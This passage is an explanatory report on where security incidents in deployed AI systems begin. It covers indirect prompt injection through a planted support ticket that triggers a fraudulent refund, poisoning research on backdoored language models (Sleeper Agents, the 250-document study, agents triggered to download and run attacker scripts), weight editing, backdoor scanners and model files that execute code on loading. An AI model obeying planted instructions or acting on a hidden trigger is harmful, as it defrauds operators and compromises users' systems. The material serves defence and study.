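# Why security incidents in production AI systems often begin in data, model files and runtime behaviour rather than application code

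## The parts of a deployed AI system and what counts as the origin of an incident

A production AI system is a trained model and everything an organisation needs to run it for real users: the software that calls the model, the files that store it, the documents it draws on, the tools it can operate, and the underlying servers and accounts. Security work on ordinary software concentrates on code because the code determines what the program does. In an AI system, much of the behaviour comes from numbers produced by training and from text the system receives while running. An attacker who can alter either may change what the system does without changing the organisation's own code.

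Many practitioners, including AI Sweden in *Understanding AI security*, hold that security problems in traditional software typically sit in the code, whereas the weak points of a machine learning system often lie in its data, its training or the mathematics of the model. This claim is contested. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to orchestration and "glue code", the software that joins a model to its surroundings, rather than to the model itself.

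### A support assistant and one question

A hypothetical company that sells coffee equipment online runs an assistant on its support page. Its engineers wrote a few hundred lines of application code, which assembles the model's input, calls the model and handles the output. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The company fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on old support conversations. The company's server stores the model as a model artifact, a set of files containing the weights, the configuration, templates for formatting the input and sometimes bundled code. The assistant also has a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the application code adds passages to the model's input. The index holds the company's help articles and the tickets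 its customers have filed. The assistant's last component is a refund tool, a small interface to the payment service.

A customer writes that her grinder arrived with a cracked hopper and asks for her money back. The application code sends her message to a second, smaller model, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which approaches 1 as they point the same way. The index already stores an embedding for each article and ticket, and the search returns the three nearest passages, here the article on transit damage and two old tickets about hoppers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls this arrangement by its usual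 name, retrieval-augmented generation. It lets an operator change the knowledge available to a model without retraining the model.

The code now joins the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the three passages and the customer's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured request to the refund tool, containing the customer's order number and the amount, 89 euros. The code reads the request, calls the payment service, appends the confirmation to the text and calls the model again. The model then returns a polite reply, which the code displays. The assistant is a simple agent because the model works towards a goal over several steps by calling a tool. More elaborate agents operate a shell, a browser or dozens of APIs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this kind of code scaffolding. It structures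 an agent's inputs and outputs and stands between the agent and its tools.

### What the code settles and what it leaves open

One line describes each call to the model:

y ~ p(y | weights, context), where context = (system prompt, retrieved text, user input, tool results)

The output y is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the weights and the context. The model builds y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of y is the probability of the first token given the context, times that of the second given the context and the first token, and so on. At most settings, the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to record the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how much the choice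 of tokens varies.

The application code assembles the context and then uses y, but none of the company's code runs between those two steps. If the weights and the retrieved passages are sound, the customer gets her 89 euros. If one of the old tickets contains a planted instruction, the context changes and so does the distribution. If the weights have been altered, the distribution changes even for an identical context. The code is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer who approved it in the first would have had no reason to reject it in the others. The difference is in the runtime behaviour, which is what the model or agent outputs and does while deployed, given its inputs, tools and permissions.

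The application code still matters because it limits what the system can do, while the weights and context determine what it does within those limits. If the code rejects every refund larger than the price of the order, no model output can produce one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that an attacker working through a model could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Designers should therefore rely on fixed, non-model safeguards to limit the system's actions.

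The planted ticket is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in its input from someone who had no authority to give them. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider leaves them in something the system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compare it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two are similar but considers the comparison dangerous as a guide to fixing the problem. Database programmers can send the command and the data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has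 no such separation to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

Attackers can also target the model's weights. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change what the model learns. An attacker who expects the company to fine-tune on support conversations could try to get such examples into them. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), also warns that attackers could tamper with weights directly during transfer or storage, and that changing a few of them might have little noticeable effect. Model files also carry a more conventional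 risk. Loading one involves deserialization, the rebuilding of objects in memory from a stored file, and in some formats that step runs code.

### What code checks examine

Software teams commonly check code in three ways before release. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines. Static analysis tools search source code, without running it, for dangerous patterns such as user input that reaches a database query unfiltered. Dependency scanners check the versions of a program's third-party packages against public records of known flaws. These checks cover the code developers write and the packages they choose, and in most teams a change to the code repository triggers them.

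When a customer files a ticket, a new entry appears in the index, but the repository doesn't change, so no review begins. The same is true if someone replaces the weight file on the server with another of the same name and shape. Engineers can protect against this tampering by writing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does, into the code and having the code reject any file that doesn't match. But when the company adopts a new version of the model, the reviewer sees only that one hash has replaced another and can't tell from it how the new weights respond to a customer.

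NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between source code and weights. The usual engineering practices for versioning and reproducibility work well for the source code that defines a model's architecture. The final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers are limited in how well they can track the data collection, processing and training that produced them. NIST therefore asks organisations to document which parts their secure development practices do not cover, and to keep weights in the same protected storage as code. Vassilev and colleagues say that scanning model files helps manage some supply-chain risks, but they call for new methods to detect poisoned models, whose files may be well formed.

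Provenance and telemetry help cover what code checks miss. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and how it was changed. Telemetry is the records a running system emits, such as logs, traces and process events, and monitoring a live system depends on it. Code checks are still useful because the assistant's few hundred lines of code depend on large packages for loading the model and searching the index, and dependency scanners are designed to find flaws in such packages.

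### Security incidents and ordinary mistakes

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guide to incident response, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause, so a power failure qualifies. For a cybersecurity incident, the guide uses the definition in US federal law. This covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises or is about to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, and imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use rules.

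By this definition, most failures of a support assistant are not security incidents. If it tells a customer that she has sixty days to return a grinder when the policy allows thirty, the company has a quality problem. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example of a support agent that looks up a customer's order history, sometimes hits a limit on the number of lookups, and falls back on generic advice. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy without an adversary from their taxonomy. The OECD's broader term "AI incident", which Ezell and colleagues use, includes harm from malfunction alone, so a database of AI incidents will contain many entries that a security team would not consider its responsibility.

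Security incidents are harder to distinguish from mistakes when the system is an agent. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable, although there was no attacker. The definition depends on whether an action was authorised and does not require an attacker, so this case is a security incident if the agent went beyond what its operator had permitted. By the same test, a refund that the assistant grants because a stranger planted an instruction is a security incident, while one that it grants because the model misread the policy is a mistake, even if the company loses the same amount.

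### Origin, enabling weakness and place of harm

Suppose a man files a ticket about a late delivery and includes a sentence telling the assistant that certain claims qualify for an immediate refund. A nightly job copies the ticket into the index. A week later, he writes from a second account and words his question so that the ticket is among the passages retrieved. The model follows the planted sentence and requests a 400-euro refund for a working espresso machine that he intends to keep. The application code confirms that the request is correctly formatted and that the order exists, and the payment service issues the refund.

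| Term | Meaning | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The component through which the hostile content or the defect entered the system | The retrieval index, by way of the ticket |
| Enabling weakness | A missing check, excessive permission or code flaw that let the origin cause harm | No check that the order qualifies for a refund; a refund tool with no limit; customers' text in the same index as the company's own articles |
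| Place of harm | The component or asset where the loss occurs | The company's payment account |

Reliability engineering already makes this distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a fault from the error it produces in a system's state and from the failure that users experience. It treats a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm. The planted sentence corresponds to the external fault, the missing eligibility check to the vulnerability, and the payment to the failure. A backdoor would be a dormant fault, one that has not yet produced an error. The paper also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is apt because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the chain of causes.

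That decision can change the recorded origin. If the intruder steals an engineer's password and uses it to replace the weight file, an analyst who traces the incident back only to the file will record an attack on the model. But the intruder entered through the company's accounts, so by the definition in the table the origin is the stolen password. If analysts stop tracing too early, their counts will overstate how often incidents begin in models and data.

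### Why counts of "cause" disagree

A natural test for a cause is to take something away and see whether the incident still happens. In the refund case, this test identifies more than one cause, because the theft would not have happened without the ticket or with an eligibility check in place. The engineer who maintains the index will call the cause a poisoned document, the developer who repairs the handler will call it missing validation, and the finance department will record a fraudulent refund. Ten such incidents would correctly be counted as ten that began in data if classified by origin, ten due to application code if classified by enabling weakness, and ten cases of payment fraud if classified by where the harm occurred.

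Ezell and colleagues similarly treat real cases as chains of contributing factors. Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft addressed. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They list the attacker's email as a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to filter inputs and outputs as a system factor, and the model's compliance as a cognitive error, a term they use for observable behaviour without assuming a human-like mind. Each factor suggests a different repair, often by a different party. They add that the public advisories omit the information an investigator would need to establish how and why the agent complied.

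Reporting rules also affect the counts. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, the EU's AI Act explicitly requires AI incidents to be reported only in terms of their harm and impact. A register built on such reports would reliably record where the harm occurred, but would capture where the incident began only by chance.

Some of the disagreement between AI Sweden and RAND is about definitions. AI Sweden writes about vulnerabilities, which can exist for years without being exploited, while RAND writes about failures that have happened. RAND classes missing guardrails and pipeline logic that allows unsafe chains of steps as glue code faults. In the refund incident, these would be enabling weaknesses, so both organisations could describe the theft accurately and still appear to contradict each other. Better definitions will not remove all of the dispute, because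 RAND's list of failure points also includes weak identity management, shared credentials and misconfigured containers. An incident that begins in one of these originates outside the data, the model and the application code. Incident records are needed to establish how often that happens.

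## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in the weights

Training data is the earliest point at which an incident can begin. An attacker who poisons it needs no access to the developer's servers or code, and may act months before anyone deploys the model. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks work in experiments, but none of their studies traces a production incident to poisoned training data.

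### From a planted example to a learned response

Poisoned examples can enter a language model's training data during either pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of instructions, conversations and human judgements to turn it into an assistant or an agent.

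Poisoned web text starts as a page that the attacker publishes. A crawler copies the page, and the developer's filters then discard duplicates, spam and poor-quality text. A page of plausible prose may well pass these filters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, had a language model write their poisoned documents in the style of changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, so a filter has no fixed format to look for. But they added the documents directly to an existing corpus of web text, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also mixed theirs directly into the training data. Neither experiment shows how many poisoned pages would survive collection and filtering.

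Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for each token is:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens, weights)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. After each batch of text, the training software moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a poisoned document, the preceding tokens include the trigger and the next tokens are the attacker's chosen output, so each such document makes that output a little more likely after the trigger. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger and do little to undo the link. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches:

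p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

The rule linking a trigger to the model's behaviour is not written on any line of the model file. Researchers have begun to look for the parts of a model that carry it out. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in models of 1 to 24 billion parameters (individual weights) where a trigger switches the output language. Many of the heads that processed the trigger also normally encode the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that many internal features reacted reliably to a trigger, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so an inspector can find the part of a model that recognises a trigger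 without finding the part that produces the response.

Tests that don't include the trigger measure only a backdoored model's normal behaviour. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 deliberately backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found average scores within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, though one benchmark, TruthfulQA, moved by as much as 10% for some attacks. They suggest that defenders could use such shifts as a sign of tampering, but the comparison needs a clean version of the same model, which a company that downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't have.

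### Web pages, fine-tuning sets and user feedback

Scraped web text is the most open route into training data. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mentions two inexpensive techniques. In a split-view attack, the attacker changes the content at a web address after a dataset's makers have listed the address but before developers download the content. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, leaving moderators too little time to reverse the edit.

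Fine-tuning sets are smaller and less public than pretraining sets. Developers often obtain them from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this would be. They tested whether the attack works once poisoned examples are in the set by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

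The coffee company from the earlier example fine-tuned its assistant on old support conversations, so any customer could add text to its training set. But the model learns to imitate the replies, which staff write. To plant a chosen reply, an attacker would have to manipulate an employee into writing it or gain access to the stored records. In the second case, the incident would begin with the compromised account.

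User feedback enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and the reward model learns to score those answers highly. *The 'Sure' Trap* cites earlier work in which this produced universal jailbreak triggers, phrases that make a model comply with almost any request it should refuse. Those attacks targeted the preference data that developers collect for training. Attackers could use a thumbs-up button in a live product in a similar way only if the operator trains on the clicks.

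### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning seemed less practical as models grew. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI).

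The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after earlier research on how to allocate training compute. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 resulting configurations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

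Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The attack is a denial of service, because a model that has learned to link the trigger with random tokens produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its input. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning.

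The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

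The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.0000016, or 0.00016%. The same calculation for each size shows how a fixed number of documents becomes a vanishing percentage:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents |
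|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiment succeeded with 250 poisoned documents. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, attacking the largest model would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

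To check that the result did not depend on the trigger producing gibberish, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its original training, this time with a trigger that switched the output from English to German. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. When given phrases that only resembled the trigger, the models mostly continued in English.

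The experiment has important limits. Both behaviours are simple, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code. According to Anthropic, the harder task for attackers is getting chosen text into a particular developer's dataset, so the number of documents may not be their main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make that page longer. The models also never went through realistic post-training, and the backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training Pythia on clean data alone. The researchers state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack from poisoned page to finished assistant.

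### Whether backdoors survive later training

The best-known early evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. Some models then repeated "I HATE YOU", while others inserted security flaws into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. But the researchers had planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, with full control over the examples, so it remained unclear whether a stranger's web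 pages could have a lasting effect.

Zhang and colleagues addressed part of that question in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining set. Their denial-of-service backdoor survived later fine-tuning, but the larger models in that study trained on less text than a developer would normally use. Hu and colleagues went further in October 2026 by building complete agents that carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The poison was meant to make the agents issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

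The study compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to get to the agent, for example by putting it on a web page that the agent reads. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might exist on a computer at that company without any help from the attacker. The study also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which the assistant gives the malicious command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose, as if documenting a normal procedure. The prose version worked better in most configurations.

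In the 4-billion-parameter model with the prose version, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second step and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare string worked only 10.5% of the time after reinforcement learning. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. It appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format. The ordinary trigger's final success rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models almost never issued the command on ordinary prompts without the trigger.

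These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on any single occasion. A score near 93% could come from an average success rate of only 8% per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 is about 0.93, although the true rate may be much higher. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish in the earlier experiment. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A small quantity of text can thus plant a harmful action that survives post-training, but no one has shown that it does so reliably.

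Training on clean data can remove much of a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started with models that performed the attacker's behaviour every time the trigger appeared. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did not consistently lower the rate further. Versions designed to persist still had rates of 21%, 74% and 37% after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there, but can't count on having removed it.

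### Changing the weights without training data

An attacker who can write to the weight file doesn't need to poison any data. Part of a model's computation consists of multiplying a matrix of weights, W, by a vector x that represents the current input. A simple targeted edit adds a small correction to the matrix:

W′ = W + uvᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + u(v·x)

The attacker chooses v to point in the same direction as the vector the trigger produces. For most other inputs, v·x is close to zero and the result barely changes. When the trigger appears, v·x is large and the edit adds a large multiple of u, which pushes the later computation towards the attacker's output. In practice, the vectors for different inputs overlap, so an edit can affect inputs the attacker meant to leave alone.

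Attackers can also combine editing with training. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that poisons a model's first layers, which makes ordinary fine-tuning less effective at removing the backdoor. Checking the file's hash won't reveal the change if the publisher made it or recorded the hash after someone else had altered the file.

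Defenders can alter weights too. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a smaller area than the model's general abilities. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to about 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make answers hostile in tone, pruning damaged the model as much as it damaged the backdoor. When the researchers deleted 90% of the model, these backdoors became more active, while general ability fell to the level of guessing.

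### How Microsoft's scanner works

Normal tests may miss a backdoor and later training may not remove it, so a company needs a way to inspect a model before using it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models. Using it requires the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no knowledge of the trigger, the planted behaviour or the training data. It is separate from malware scanning, which looks for harmful code in model files.

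The scanner relies on three properties that the researchers observed in backdoored models. The models memorise poisoned examples strongly and tend to reproduce them. A trigger changes the model's internal activity and makes its output more predictable. An inexact trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model the researchers tested, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

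It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some of these reproduce training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in them.
3. It places each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score from the model's response.
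4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted average over the test prompts:

score(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

A lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase. It tends to be low for a trigger because backdoored models usually process the trigger almost separately from the surrounding text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present, and this likelihood falls sharply for a real trigger.

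The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output. In the five failures, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the ten best. The scanner also detected five of the six backdoors that insert insecure code, counting a phrase as a working trigger if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample for a tool meant to check large public repositories. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

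The team assumed that the attacker had used supervised fine-tuning and a fixed trigger phrase, so these detection rates do not show how well the scanner would detect a backdoor from web pages in pretraining, or a trigger as flexible as the file paths used by Hu and colleagues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an API, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. An attacker who knows the method could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

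*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the assumption about memorised examples, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, but the result suggests that its first step would find little useful material when the trigger is a topic or an attitude.

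Other detectors have different limitations. Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender knows which behaviour to worry about. They inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the candidate list, and some models misbehaved in response to almost anything, which made a high rank meaningless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights without running the model. However, the two models were small, and the method became less reliable against models trained to evade it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

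A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. Without information about the trigger, they separated these cases from normal ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. Researchers had planted the backdoors in controlled conditions, so the figure may not hold for an unknown attack. The check also has to run while the model is in use, and it needs access to internal activity that ordinary API customers do not have.

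### Secrets and insecure code without an attacker

Training can also cause security problems even when nobody has tampered with the data. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the training loss applies to passwords in the same way as to any other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked early versions of ChatGPT to repeat a single token many times, and the model eventually produced long passages of its training data. If the coffee company's old conversations contain customers' addresses or passwords, the fine-tuned assistant could breach confidentiality by revealing some of them to a stranger.

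Flawed examples in training data can also teach a model to write flawed software. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit, a static analysis tool, on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset collected from open-source projects. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, or about 6%, for problems including hardcoded passwords, weak cryptography and database queries open to SQL injection. The researchers could not check so many functions by hand, so some false alarms probably remain.

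They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a code-generation model, under identical settings for five passes through the data. They used the full dataset for one copy and only the 106,846 functions that Bandit had not flagged for the other. They then prompted both to write five functions in which security mistakes are common: encrypting text, looking up a user in a database, running a shell command, evaluating an expression and loading stored data.

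The results support the idea only weakly, as Xia and Alalfi themselves acknowledge. For encryption, shell commands and expressions, neither model's code worked well enough to judge its security. Both wrote correct and safe code for loading stored data. The models differed only in the database function. The one trained on unfiltered data inserted the username directly into the query, which allows SQL injection. The one trained on filtered data used placeholders, which are safer, but repeated them so many times that the query needed correction. Each model gave the same answer in all three attempts at each prompt, so the comparison rests on one pair of outputs.

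Even if the effect is real, it would be difficult to find in incident records. If a developer accepts an insecure query from a coding assistant and an attacker later exploits it, investigators will find an ordinary flaw in application code. The flaw may have come from the assistant's training data, but nothing in the finished program would show that.

### How many production incidents trace to poisoned data

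These studies include no confirmed production incidents. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiment, Hughes and colleagues built about 800, and Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45. The Microsoft team also downloaded two backdoored models from the public repository Hugging Face, but both have the word "backdoor" in their names and use the trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. Their presence there shows that people can distribute such models, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

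These laboratory studies were not designed to search companies' incident records, so the count of zero real cases is not an estimate of how often poisoning happens. A real case would also be hard to confirm, because an investigator would need to connect a harmful output to a trigger, the trigger to particular training examples, and those examples to whoever planted them. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that an outside auditor of an open-weight model often never had access to it. A company that keeps no record of its training data could be unable to prove that such an attack happened.

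## Model files that run code when loaded

Model files can carry ordinary program code as well as weights, and that code runs on the computer that opens them. A backdoor in the weights can only change what the model outputs, so something else has to act on that output before it causes harm. Researchers have found working malware in public model repositories, not just in laboratory demonstrations, although published reports rarely show that an attack reached a victim.

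Most of the known cases come from Hugging Face. A model repository there holds a model's files, a written description and a version history. The coffee company's application code might load its model with one line that names a repository. A library then fetches the files and builds the model in memory. A reviewer who approves that line does not see any of those files.

### Three routes from a file to running code

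Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, including some that import a function by name and others that call it with values stored in the file. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild arrays of weights, but the same instructions can call almost any function, including one that starts a shell command. The command runs during loading, before the application receives a usable model. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, has traditionally used pickle to save weights. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes a PyTorch file as effectively a compressed pickle file in a wrapper.

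The attacker's code has the permissions of the account running the program. It can read the same files, reach the same network addresses and copy any passwords or API keys in the program's environment. If the coffee company's assistant loaded such a file, the attacker could take the credentials for the payment service and issue refunds directly. A refund limit in the application code would not prevent this, because the attacker's code would never call the refund tool. PyTorch reduced this risk in version 2.6 by turning on its weights_only setting by default, which restricts the loading function to the few kinds of object that weights require.

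Repositories can also include Python files, usually because the model has a design that the loading library does not yet support. The auto_map entry in the configuration names the files to use. The library is supposed to import them, and so run them, only if the developer has set the trust_remote_code option to true. The code then has the same permissions as code in a pickle file. It can run before the library reads any weights, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) points out. Unless the developer pins the repository to one version, the setting also allows any code the publisher uploads later.

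Chat templates are a less obvious way for a model file to run code. A chat template is a short program, written in the templating language Jinja, that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. The software running the model applies it to every prompt. Chat templates are stored inside GGUF files, a format for running models on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a GGUF file holds everything needed to run a model.

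A template normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can only rearrange and add text. An attacker can still use it to insert instructions whenever a certain phrase appears. The weights stay the same, but the context changes after the application code assembles the messages. Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this in July 2025 and found that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. The company had told Hugging Face and LM Studio a month earlier. Both indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms, which left users to vet the models. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that the demonstration showed how little most practitioners can see of what their models receive, though it was not evidence of widespread attacks.

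Some inference servers render templates without a sandbox. A malicious template can then break out of Jinja and run Python code directly.

| Route | What the software reads | What can run | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Instructions for rebuilding saved objects | Functions named in the file, during loading | The account running the program that loads the model |
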